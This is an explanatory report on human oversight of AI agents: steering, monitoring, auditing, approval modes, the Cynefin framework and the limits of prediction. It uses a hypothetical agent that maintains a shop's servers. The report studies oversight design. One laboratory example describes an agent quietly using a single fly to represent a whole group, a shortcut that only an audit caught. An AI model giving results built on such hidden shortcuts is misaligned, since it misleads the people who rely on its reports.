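# Overseeing AI agents in complex and chaotic situations

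## AI agents, oversight and the argument to be tested

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools. A chatbot uses the same kind of model but only writes replies, whereas an agent can also open files, run code, log in to websites or change the settings of other machines. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents in their work. They counted coding tools such as Claude Code and Cline as agents, but not programs that only complete the line a developer is typing.

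A run starts when the user states a goal in plain language. The model interprets the goal in light of any instructions, files and notes from earlier work it has, and breaks it into steps. A second component, which *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls the action layer, carries out the steps using tools, memory and outside services. The results go back to the model, which may change the plan if, for example, a command fails, a file is missing or a search returns something unexpected. The run ends with an output and a trace, which is a record of what the agent did. Nobody writes down the sequence of actions beforehand. Because the agent decides how to do the task, the user hands over discretion as well as labour, as Passi and Singh put it. Failures can arise anywhere in the gap between goal, plan and execution.

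Oversight means supervising an agent so that people notice, limit and correct its failures. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that this work is deliberate. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them time, and those people must monitor the system and intervene when necessary. To intervene, they need enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. The supervisor is the person or team responsible for an agent's actions while it works, and is often the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who wants the task done usually also grants permissions, checks the results and is expected to foresee the harm.

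### Before, during and after

People can oversee an agent before it acts, while it acts and afterwards. Passi and Singh call these steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

A supervisor can steer an agent by restricting it or by helping it. The supervisor can limit the folders the agent may open, the services it may call and the computing time it may use, and can require permission for certain actions. The supervisor can also explain the background, split a large task into small ones, or go over the plan with the agent before it starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers do both. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this stage. It proposes that the person who delegates write a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work in order of priority, the boundaries of what the agent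 may do, the considerations it should weigh where the rules give no answer, and the conditions under which it must turn to a human. The paper's example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. If she had to approve each reply, delegating the work would save her little effort.

While the agent runs, the supervisor can follow the record of its actions, answer its requests for approval, redirect it or stop it. Good monitoring may require very little information. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where agents had to classify the leg movements of fruit flies from video data. A researcher there relied on a plot of two lines, one for each front leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it does not, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong, whatever the later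 numbers look like. For long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every step as impossible. It recommends human decisions at defined points, with strictness depending on the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

Auditing comes last. The supervisor reads the output and the trace, reconstructs what happened, makes any repairs and changes the set-up for the next run. In one case from the same laboratory, only an audit could have caught the error. An agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off, and its figures fell within the accepted tolerance. When the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to average. Such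 audits take time even for trivial tasks. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, divides human oversight into more specific roles. A person may set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a transaction, watch, intervene, inspect the result or investigate an incident, and sees different things in each role. For example, someone who approves a plan in outline cannot catch a wrong value in a command the agent issues twenty minutes later.

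Oversight fixed in advance means all the arrangements that settle what is acceptable before the agent acts, including rules, permissions, written specifications and approvals. An approval can come in the middle of a run, but it still counts because the supervisor decides before the action takes place, with only a forecast of its effects.

### An agent that looks after a shop's servers

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of keeping its servers running. The shop runs on about twenty separate programs, called services. One handles the shopping cart, another payments, another the product pages, and most depend on several others. The agent's goal is to let customers buy things at any hour without waiting.

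Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) built test systems of this kind in *SRE-Marathon*, and the details here follow theirs. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services available.) The agent starts work every two minutes and receives the history of alerts so far and its own notes from earlier rounds. Some of its tools only let it read alerts, measurements, logs, the path of a customer's request from service to service, the map of which service depends on which, and the source code. Other tools let it change the live shop. It can restart a service, run more copies of it, return it to an earlier version, alter its configuration, switch features on or off, or write a correction to the code and put it into operation.

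The alerts are not grouped by cause, and a fault in one service often produces symptoms in another. When Tian and colleagues introduced several faults at once, between 39 and 76 per cent of the alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one fault. In a test meant to strain the agents, with about sixty faults in an hour, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents frequently traced a fault to its source but almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active.

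The server agent is limited in two ways. The first is its permissions, which determine what it can reach. A layer of software between the agent and the shop checks the target of every change, confines the agent to the shop's own machines, caps the number of changes per round and blocks some operations, such as deleting the whole installation or reading protected passwords. The second is whether the agent has to ask before acting, which is modelled on a commercial product, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that in review mode the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and an administrator approves or denies it, while in autonomous mode the agent makes the change at once and reports it. Microsoft advises review mode for incidents on live systems. After two to four weeks, customers can switch the kinds of request they always approve to autonomous mode.

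The shop has followed that advice. Its supervisor is the engineer on call, who lets the agent restart single services and add copies without asking. Every other change needs the engineer's approval. The engineer can also pause the agent, take away its credentials and restore an earlier state of the shop.

On an ordinary day, when checkout slows down, the agent reads the logs and finds that the payment service has been running short of memory since a new version went live. It plans to restart the service now and return to the old version if memory use climbs again. It restarts the service without asking for approval. Twenty minutes later it asks to go back to the old version and states what it expects to happen. Microsoft's sample request has the same form, with a description of the problem, a proposed restart and a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An engineer approves the agent's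 request, checkout recovers, and the next morning the team reads the trace and decides whether the agent may make this kind of change alone in future.

### Six premises

Some writers doubt that such arrangements can cope in less ordinary situations. *Agentic AI Governance*, an article for IT managers by Stevens-Hall of the software vendor BMC Helix, comes close to the full argument, though Stevens-Hall would keep strict rules for authority, security and consequential actions. The version below is more sweeping, and each of its steps can be right or wrong independently of the others.

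1. Most oversight of AI agents settles in advance which actions are acceptable. The server agent's permissions, its cap on changes and the engineer's list of free actions are all of this type, and so is the approval of a return to an old version. Stevens-Hall sees the same assumption behind the permissions, approval procedures and defined roles that IT departments have refined over decades. Baum and colleagues think that agents push oversight further in this direction, since constant intervention would destroy the autonomy that makes an agent worth having.

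2. Settling this in advance requires knowing what the actions will cause. The engineer lets the agent restart services because a restart, as far as anyone knows, costs a minute of downtime and does nothing else. Behind such judgements lies what Kurtz and Snowden, in *The new dynamics of strategy*, call the assumption of order: causes and effects have links that people can discover and test, so an understanding of past behaviour yields the best practice for the future.

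3. In complex situations people learn what their actions cause only afterwards, and in chaotic ones they cannot learn it while it matters. Both terms come from Cynefin, a framework by the management researcher Dave Snowden that sorts situations by how people can come to know cause and effect; clear and complicated situations are the more orderly kinds. According to Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, people in a complex situation can understand why things happen "only in retrospect". In a chaotic one, the relationships shift constantly and a search for the right answer is pointless. For the shop, a complex situation might be a slowdown that arises between a new discount feature, a data store and the habit of impatient customers of reloading the page. The team can explain it the next day, and nobody could have predicted it. In a chaotic situation, services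 fail on all sides and the picture changes faster than the engineer can read.

4. Oversight fixed in advance therefore fails in complex and chaotic situations. A permitted restart may bring down a service that was holding the others up, while the action that would help may be on the forbidden list. The engineer's approval is worth no more than the forecast that came with the request. Mitchell and colleagues reach a neighbouring conclusion from the design of agents: because an agent is meant to find its own way through many different tasks, nobody can list all its possible sequences of actions and failures before deployment, so people have to judge its conduct while it runs.

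5. Probing works better, or, when time is short, acting first. A probe is a small, limited action taken mainly to learn how a situation responds, and it is safe to fail if its failure would do only small and recoverable harm. The engineer might have the agent send one customer in a hundred to the old version of the payment service and watch what changes. Acting first means containing the damage before anyone understands it, for instance by closing checkout altogether. Snowden and Boone recommend probes for complex situations and immediate action to "stanch the bleeding" in chaotic ones. *Why GenAI-based coding agents are a complex domain in Cynefin* (2026) already carries the advice on probing over to agents that write software. Stevens-Hall, too, wants supervisors to watch what develops among agents, strengthen the useful patterns and dampen the harmful ones.

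6. Supervisors of AI agents can do this well enough. The engineer on call has to recognise what kind of situation the shop is in, choose a probe or a first move, read the result correctly and do it all in time, although the agent has done most of the work so far and the engineer has seen only part of it.

The claim that oversight fixed in advance fails in these situations is an inference from the three premises before it, so a reader who rejects any of them can reject the inference. The claim about probing is a comparison and needs separate evidence, because the failure of one method doesn't show that another works better. Even if probing works well for experienced crisis managers, an engineer with ninety seconds and an agent's log might not be able to do it.

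The argument borrows from several disciplines. Complexity science, which studies patterns that arise among many interacting parts with nobody directing them, contributes the idea that some outcomes are hard to predict. Cynefin grew out of knowledge management, the study of how organisations keep and share what their members know. Management theory and economics contribute the model of delegation in which a superior sets goals and limits beforehand and judges the results afterwards. Human factors research, the study of people working with machines, contributes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of the supervisor as someone who plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. The psychology of naturalistic decision-making examines how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure and uncertainty. Klein (1993) surveyed this field for equipment designers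 in *Naturalistic Decision Making*. Organisation researchers have added the study of sensemaking, which is how people build and revise an account of what is going on. Most of this work is older than today's agents and concerns people dealing with other people or with simpler machines. Research on how anyone oversees an agent in practice is still scarce, as Dhanorkar and colleagues note.

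## Clear, complicated, complex and chaotic situations

The claim that supervisors sometimes cannot know beforehand what an agent's action will cause relies on Cynefin, a framework that Dave Snowden began developing at IBM in 1999. Kurtz and Snowden chose the name, a Welsh word that roughly means habitat, as a reminder that people's histories and loyalties shape their decisions more than they realise. They first used the framework to distinguish formal communities of staff from informal ones, and by 2003 they had extended it to strategy and government policy. At that point they called its two orderly domains known and knowable. Snowden and Boone renamed these simple and complicated, and Snowden now says clear instead of simple.

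The four main domains differ in how cause relates to effect, what constrains the parts of the system, and the order of steps that Snowden and his co-authors recommend.

| Domain | Cause and effect | Constraints | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The same cause brings the same effect, and any reasonable person can see it | Fixed: one accepted way to act | Sense, categorise, respond |
| Complicated | Stable links exist, but finding them takes time or expertise | Governing: rules set limits, with several good answers inside them | Sense, analyse, respond |
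| Complex | The links make sense only in hindsight and may not repeat | Enabling: the parts and the system constrain one another | Probe, sense, respond |
| Chaotic | Nobody can make out a link | None that has any effect | Act, sense, respond |

Kurtz and Snowden also describe the domains by how strongly a centre controls the parts and how strongly the parts are connected to each other. In clear and complicated situations, the centre's control is strong. In complex ones, it is weak, but the parts are strongly connected to each other, so patterns form and last without anyone directing them. In chaotic ones, both the central control and the connections between parts are weak.

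### The shop in each domain

Say the online shop's payment service crashes with an out-of-memory error. This has happened eleven times since spring, and a restart has fixed it each time. The server agent reads the alert, matches it to the known crash and restarts the service. Kurtz and Snowden consider set procedures mandatory in clear situations like this one.

When product pages take six seconds to load and an agent traces the delay to one database query, the situation is complicated and calls for analysis. The database may lack an index, or last week's code may fetch ten times the data it needs. The agent can compare timings from before and after the release to find out which explanation is right before it changes anything. Several fixes would work, which is why Snowden and Boone speak of "good practice" in complicated situations and keep "best practice" for clear ones. Kurtz and Snowden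 warn that a small mistake in an assumption can lead experts to a false conclusion that is hard to trace.

Now suppose no single service is faulty, but all of them are slow. The cart service responds late, so the services that call it repeat their requests, which slows it further. The agent adds copies of the cart service. Each copy opens its own connections to the database, the database slows down, and payments begin to fail. Reading more of the logs will explain what has happened so far, but it won't show what the next change will do, because that change will alter the traffic. Kurtz and Snowden write that in complex situations "every intervention is also a diagnostic, and every diagnostic an intervention". They advise probing until a pattern appears, then strengthening it if useful and breaking it up if harmful. For example, the engineer might stop one service from repeating its requests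 and watch the queues.

In a spreading outage, the cart, the search page and the login fail within a minute of one another, and then monitoring stops reporting on half the shop. The agent's notes from its last round are already out of date. Waiting for a pattern would let the damage spread. The engineer first acts to restore some stability, perhaps by closing checkout and suspending the agent's permission to make changes. The engineer then looks for what still works and tries to bring the rest into a state where probing it is informative.

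Real incidents span several domains. Snowden and Boone describe how Walter Gasior, deputy police chief in Palatine, near Chicago, responded after seven people were murdered in a restaurant there in 1993. He had to use the media to stem a panic (chaotic), keep the department's routine going (clear), call in experts (complicated) and calm the town over the following weeks (complex). For this last task he set up a forum where parents, pupils, teachers and business owners could share their concerns and hear the facts. Similarly, while checkout is failing in an outage, somebody may still have to renew an expiring security certificate, a clear task with a known procedure.

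The fifth domain is confusion, which earlier versions of the framework called disorder. It has no causal relation, type of constraint or sequence of its own, because the uncertainty is about which of the other domains applies. Snowden and Boone advise leaders to break the situation into parts, assign each part to one of the other domains and treat it accordingly.

### From clear to chaotic

Kurtz and Snowden consider the boundary between the clear and chaotic domains the most dangerous. A long stable period teaches people which signals matter, and they stop noticing the others. They fit awkward facts into their existing model and may punish whoever objects. The system keeps working until it breaks, and then nobody has a procedure for what they see. Snowden and Boone think most falls into chaos happen because success has made people complacent. They advise leaders to give dissenters a way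 to warn them, anonymously if necessary.

The shop could collapse this way through its restarts. A restarted service begins with an empty memory and has to fetch everything from the database again. This did no harm while the shop was small, but trade has since doubled. One evening the agent restarts the product service, the extra requests slow the database, and other services stop responding. The agent mistakes their alerts for the familiar crash and follows the procedure that has always worked, restarting them too. Each restart sends the database even more requests.

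Kurtz and Snowden say that after a collapse, people often accept a harsh form of order that they would have refused before. It brings relief at first, but then becomes rigid and collapses too. A ban on all restarts after that evening would fit this pattern. Kurtz and Snowden also argue that the longer stability lasts, the more likely collapse becomes. Their historical examples, such as the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo, make this plausible but don't show how often it happens.

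### Several meanings of "chaos"

In *The chaos word* (2024), a post for The Cynefin Co, the firm he founded, Snowden acknowledged that Cynefin uses "chaos" in several senses and that he "may have been overconfident" in thinking his account of the chaotic domain was clear. One sense is an accidental loss of constraints, a sudden fall into randomness that never lasts because somebody soon imposes order. Another is a process an organisation sets up deliberately, asking its whole workforce a question and keeping people from conferring so that it can combine their independent judgements. Snowden likens this second kind to deterministic chaos, a mathematical idea that bears on how far ahead anyone can predict.

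He also denies that the traffic in Mumbai is chaotic. The drivers respond closely to one another and will steer around a pedestrian who walks straight across, so the traffic "just appears chaotic to a stranger".

By that standard the spreading outage isn't chaotic either. Failures spread through the shop because its services depend on one another, so there are plenty of constraints, and the engineer only lacks the time to identify them. The outage does fit Kurtz and Snowden's original description, which includes relations that nobody can perceive and too little time to investigate. In this report, "chaotic" likewise means that people can find no usable link between cause and effect while they need to act.

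### In the world or in the observer?

Kurtz and Snowden write that the Cynefin framework is about perception and understanding, not "objective" reality. Yet they base it on three "ontological states", or ways things can be: order, complexity and chaos. They also insist that some situations lack order for reasons other than poor investigation or scarce resources. In 2003 they were still trying to separate how people perceive a situation from how it is.

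This difference matters for oversight. If the shop's overload is complex because of how the services interact, even a much better informed supervisor will not predict what the next change will do. If it is complex only because no engineer can read the logs of twenty services at once, it may be only complicated for an agent that reads them all in seconds.

In *Cynefin, Statistics and Decision Analysis*, the statistician Simon French (2012) treats the type of situation as depending largely on what the observer knows. In his account, people in a complex situation can name possible causes and effects but don't know how they fit together, and a situation becomes "known" through repeated experience. Kurtz and Snowden partly agree, but they mean what an organisation or a society knows. By their definition, an engineer who has never seen the memory crash is still in a clear situation if a colleague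 has written down the fix.

Perhaps the most useful approach is to ask whether a particular supervisor, with particular tools, can work out what an action will do to the system before having to act. It is then true by definition that people in complex situations learn the effects of their actions only afterwards. Evidence is still needed on how often agents put their supervisors in such situations, and on whether better tools or a redesigned system, for instance one with fuller specifications, would make those situations rarer.

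### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

Kurtz and Snowden have a group sort situations into the domains. In their workshops, people write events and problems on notes and agree on extreme cases for the four corners of a wall. They place the other notes by comparing them with these cases, then argue about the boundaries until they agree. The organisers first try to remove large differences in rank, because participants otherwise watch where the boss puts things. Without such a process, people tend to treat a disputed problem as part of the domain where they feel strongest, so those who like order make rules and experts ask for more data.

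Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment*, an article from a provider of management training, offers a quicker test for an engineer on call, who cannot convene a workshop. The test has three questions: are the parameters known, is there a right answer that someone can verify, and can anyone assess cause and effect before acting? Two or three negative answers indicate complexity. However, answering the third question requires the same judgement that the engineer finds hard.

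In practice, the agent may classify the situation before its overseer does. The agent's request for approval includes a forecast, so it presents every situation as predictable, and therefore as clear or complicated. Duke CE, drawing on a RAND study, argues more generally that an AI system that determines the available options can settle the outcome before anyone consciously chooses.

When people treat a complex situation as orderly, they act confidently on a false forecast. French's example is the Chernobyl accident. He thinks the authorities at first faced a knowable problem, the spread of radioactive contamination. As the accident disrupted whole communities, they kept treating it as a technical matter of radiation protection and neglected the social harm, until the people affected essentially rejected every protective measure. A later project, ETHOS, involved local residents in rebuilding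 a decent life there. In the shop, the same mistake leads the agent to add the copies that overload the database. *Tool 21*, a Wageningen University guide to Cynefin, describes the same mistake among development agencies, which often demand "best practices" for problems that have none.

The reverse mistake, treating a clear situation as complex, wastes time. An engineer who experiments on a known crash keeps customers waiting for a fix that is already documented, and Kurtz and Snowden warn against believing that everything is complex. In a spreading outage, careful analysis and patient probing both take too long. But if the engineer mistakes an ordinary slowdown for chaos and closes checkout, the shop needlessly loses an evening's sales.

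People can also keep using emergency methods after the emergency ends. Snowden and Boone recall that Rudy Giuliani's top-down style was effective in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but drew wide criticism in his everyday work as mayor. How much an engineer should fear each of these mistakes depends on how fast the damage grows and whether anyone can undo it, which the engineer can't tell from the name of the domain.

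### Critics, a defender and one measurement

Critics have objected that terms such as "known", "sense" and "categorise" are ambiguous and that the framework needs a more rigorous foundation. This ambiguity could change what an engineer does in a chaotic situation. Snowden and Boone want a leader to re-establish order by command, but French reads the same sequence, act-sense-respond, as trial and error, or "poke it and see what happens". An engineer who followed Snowden and Boone would close checkout, while one who followed French would try something and watch. In *More on principles and decision-time*, Tom Graves, blogging as tetradian (2012), rejects the advice itself because he thinks it describes one tactic among several, often the wrong one. He also thinks Cynefin's answer to chaos amounts to running away from it.

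Kurtz and Snowden say that the framework's value lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in its effect on the people who use it. But researchers can measure an effect on people's decisions, so the framework still needs testing. Kurtz and Snowden's evidence is their experience of their own workshops, nearly all of which ended with participants expressing surprise. In one, the only items in the chaotic area were accidents that the organisers had told the group to include, and a participant said, "We are being complacent, aren't we?" That is a real change of view, but nobody checked whether the group went on to make better decisions.

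French at first saw little advantage in Cynefin over older ways of classifying decisions, and he still doesn't claim that it lets people discuss anything they couldn't discuss without it. He came to value it while working with Carmen Niculae on emergencies in which the authorities had dealt well with the physical danger but still lost the public's confidence. He treats the boundaries between domains as soft and uses the domains mainly to choose methods of analysis. Simulation, for example, suits known and knowable situations, where analysts understand cause and effect well enough to build a model. For complex situations, he suggests expert judgement, scenarios and simpler models. This is a good reason to consider the domain before choosing a method, though it helps only if people can identify the domain.

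*Amidst Uncertainty* (Kemell, Ventilä and colleagues, 2019) reports how often two researchers placed the same decision in the same domain. One of them had founded a software company in Finland and recorded its decisions in a video diary for six months. The founder and a colleague then independently sorted 136 decisions into domains, using written criteria such as how soon the effects would show. They agreed on 89 (65.4 per cent). After the colleague had read the founder's reasons, 22 disagreements remained, which the colleague settled with a third researcher. If both had assigned domains at random, in the proportions of the final result, they would have agreed on roughly 35 per cent. The researchers did much better than that, but they still disagreed about one decision in three, even though they had written criteria and hindsight and were not dealing with an emergency.

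Kemell and colleagues give two reasons why such judgements vary. Expertise can make a complicated decision look simple, as it sometimes did for the founder. The level of detail also matters, because deciding to seek funding is simple, while securing it can be anything from simple to chaotic. They classed only 21 of the decisions as complex and none as chaotic, although earlier researchers had placed software startups between those two domains.

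The study didn't test whether sorting decisions makes them better. Neither Kurtz and Snowden nor Snowden and Boone report comparing people who use the Cynefin framework to make decisions with people who don't. On this evidence, Cynefin is a useful vocabulary, but its benefit as a decision aid is unproven.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

*Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable*, a March 2026 newsletter from The Cynefin Co, uses the domains to divide work between people and machines. In clear situations, machines do most of the work, while people design the rules and watch for drift. In complicated ones, machines help with the analysis and people decide. In complex ones, people must lead the probing, and machines can help detect patterns after the experiments. In chaotic ones, only people can lead. People also determine which domain they are in. The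 firm sells training, guides and software based on the framework, and the newsletter ends by advertising one of the firm's events.

The newsletter assumes its claim about complex situations more than it argues for it. It gives two reasons, that machines optimise within known parameters and that they cannot understand why anything matters, but cites no evidence for either. The first describes a fixed set of rules better than an agent that revises its own plan. The second would not stop an agent from probing the system, because it could stop one service from repeating its requests and read the queues without understanding why the shop matters to anyone. Tests could show whether it would choose good probes and interpret the results correctly. French also confined AI to known and knowable situations in 2012, arguing instead that it needed large sets of training examples from repetitive work.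 That argument is weaker now that agents take on tasks for which nobody has collected such examples.

Duke CE makes a fuller case for people, but divides the work differently. It gives AI much of the complicated work in which the Cynefin Co wants people to lead, so the domains alone evidently don't determine who should do what. Duke CE concedes that people predict no better than machines in complex situations, but holds that only people can redefine a problem, invent options without precedent and take responsibility for a choice whose outcome nobody can know. Its example of invention is the boxer Muhammad Ali, who beat George Foreman in 1974 with a strategy nobody had used before. This example doesn't show that machines can't invent such options.

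Responsibility is a stronger reason, because an organisation can insist that a person answer for the outcome no matter how capable the agent is. But an engineer can answer for an agent's probes, just as they already answer for its restarts.

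## How far the effects of an action can be predicted

How well people can predict the effects of an action depends on the system it affects. An engineer can usually predict what restarting one service will do, but predicting the effects of offering a discount to a million customers is much harder. Predictions fail when small errors grow, when people react to events and to one another, and when a system's parts are so closely connected that one fault causes others. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

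### Small errors that grow

Nobody can measure the present state of a system perfectly. Often this matters little, because a small error at the start stays small. In a system that is chaotic in the mathematical sense, which is narrower than Cynefin's, the error grows exponentially, even if the system follows fixed rules and nothing happens by chance. After a time t, the error is roughly the initial error multiplied by e^(λt), where e is about 2.718. A forecast stops being useful once its error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the prediction horizon:

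T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

T is how far ahead a forecast stays accurate enough to be useful. λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. The tolerance and the initial error must be in the same units, such as degrees or customers per minute.

If λ is 0.5 per day, errors double about every 1.4 days. With an initial error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the ratio of tolerance to error is 100. Its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and dividing that by λ gives a horizon of about 9.2 days. Measuring ten times more accurately reduces the initial error to 0.001 but adds only about 4.6 days, and another tenfold improvement adds the same amount. Halving λ would help more, because it would double the original horizon to about 18.4 days without any improvement in measurement.

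If the gap between the forecast and the actual traffic in the online shop doubled every two minutes during an outage, measurements ten times as precise would extend the engineer's useful forecast by less than seven minutes.

Even this is optimistic for some systems, because the formula assumes that errors grow at the same rate however small they are. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in physics-based weather models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, because small-scale disturbances feed into larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the prediction horizon by less than the last, and no measurement, however good, can push it past a certain limit, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

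### People who react to one another

Social media posts are a good test of whether anyone can predict collective behaviour, because the platform records every step of their spread. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times users would pass on a link posted on Twitter. They collected 852 million posts from February 2015, by 51 million users, with links to 100 popular English-language websites. Like an engineer approving an action, they used only information available beforehand. They knew each post's subject and website, the user's number of followers, and how far the user's earlier posts and the same link had already spread. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of data and tested them on the last.

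Martin and colleagues scored their models by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their best model reached 0.42 on all posts, and 0.48 on the 183 million for which they had complete data. Models that used only the content of the post stayed below 0.05. The success of the user's earlier posts predicted almost as well on its own as all the information combined, so they doubt that more data would help much.

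A low R² can mean that the model is poor or that the outcome depends on luck. To separate these explanations, the researchers simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew who posted first and how infectious each post was. They ran each combination of first poster and infectiousness 1,000 times. When all posts were equally infectious, the best possible R² was about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15 per cent between posts, it fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the exact value for each post. Errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered R². In one setting, it dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

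The simulated users passed posts on with a fixed probability and never changed their habits. The simulation therefore shows how luck accumulates when people copy one another, but leaves out people who learn, plan or try to outwit a rule.

Prediction gets easier once events are under way. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, 2014) studied photos shared on Facebook and found that the more shares a photo already had, the more predictable its further growth became. Martin and colleagues call using such early data "peeking" and exclude it, because it cannot guide a choice made before the start. But it gives someone overseeing an agent a reason to keep watching after approving an action, since two minutes in they may be able to make a good forecast that was impossible beforehand.

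Individual lives are also hard to predict. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), 160 teams predicted six outcomes for families in a long-running American study. The teams had rich data and modern machine learning, yet the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. One task was predicting children's school grades at age 15 from information collected between birth and age 9. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), the teams had 12,942 facts about each family and 2,121 children to learn from, and the best R² was 0.19.

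To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved his schoolwork from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. A survey at age 9 could not have recorded this later change. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it.

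Prediction error can be split into two parts. Learning error arises because the model has not found the true pattern, and more cases or better methods can reduce it. Irreducible error is the variation that remains among people who look identical in the data. It is irreducible only for a given set of facts and a given length of time ahead, so a forecaster who can observe more, or who needs to look less far ahead, faces a different limit. In the shop, better monitoring or a forecast for ten minutes instead of a day could also change the limit.

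Later work suggests that the kind of data matters. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a study of people born in Britain in 1958, reports that language models used essays to predict these outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. This is evidence against treating the American result as a general limit, although the study covers different outcomes in a single generation.

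A forecast can also change what it forecasts. If the shop announces that checkout will be slow at eight o'clock, customers may come at seven and make checkout slow then. A published forecast is correct only if it still comes true after people have reacted to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that sometimes no such forecast exists. It proposes forecasting what will happen under each of several conditions, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures for different levels of emissions. The shop could forecast the load with and without an announcement, but this helps only if it can predict how customers will behave in each case.

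### Tightly coupled parts

A system can also surprise its operators when every part of it is well understood. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The accident involved several faults, none of which would have been serious alone. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Because other readings suggested that the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply.

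Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system. Its parts interact in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot see, and they are tightly coupled, so a fault in one quickly affects the next, with little slack or time to step in. He called the accidents "normal" because he believed that a system with both properties will eventually have one, however careful its staff, even if such accidents are rare. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control objected that well-trained organisations run systems of this kind for years with very few accidents. Perrow's theory is hard to test against their evidence, because a long safe period may only mean that the accident has not happened yet.

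The overload caused by the services' repeated requests shows that the shop has both properties. The 2025 review article *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* finds the same danger of cascading failure in AI systems and their surroundings, particularly where AI is connected to critical infrastructure.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should have control. Tight coupling requires strict central rules because there is no time to deliberate, but hidden interactions require people on the spot who can depart from the rules. A company's engineers can ease this conflict by loosening the coupling in its shop, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. They can slow the spread of a fault by making a service wait longer before each repeated request, or by holding orders in a queue while the payment service recovers.

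### AI weather models

Weather was long the standard example of a system that defeats prediction, and AI models now forecast it very well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that these models outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures, at a tiny fraction of the computing cost. One earlier estimate held that forecasting from data alone would need 10^30 years of records, but today's models learn from about 40. The AI model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on weather records gave useful forecasts for 9.1 days. (Its closeness to the 9.2 days calculated above is a coincidence.)

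AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, because tiny errors grow far more slowly in them than in physics-based models. To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small disturbances. Errors grew about eight times more slowly in an AI model that learned only from the slow variables, at widely spaced times, than in the true system. A model that learned from all the variables at short intervals reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first model's. Pangu-Weather, a published AI weather model, shows the same pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days.

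The models therefore succeed partly because they leave out detail. They learn how small disturbances affect large patterns without tracking each disturbance and its errors. In the formula above, a coarser description can have a smaller λ. Similarly, a server agent might forecast total database load for the next half-hour, even though nobody could predict which customer's payment will fail.

AI weather models are weaker at predicting extreme events. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that they fail to forecast unprecedented events, or "gray swans". *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tested four recent models that give probabilities, concludes that future models need better physical constraints to predict extreme events reliably. The nearest equivalent to a gray swan for the engineer is an outage unlike any the shop has had before, which is when a forecast is most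 needed.

### AI forecasters of world events

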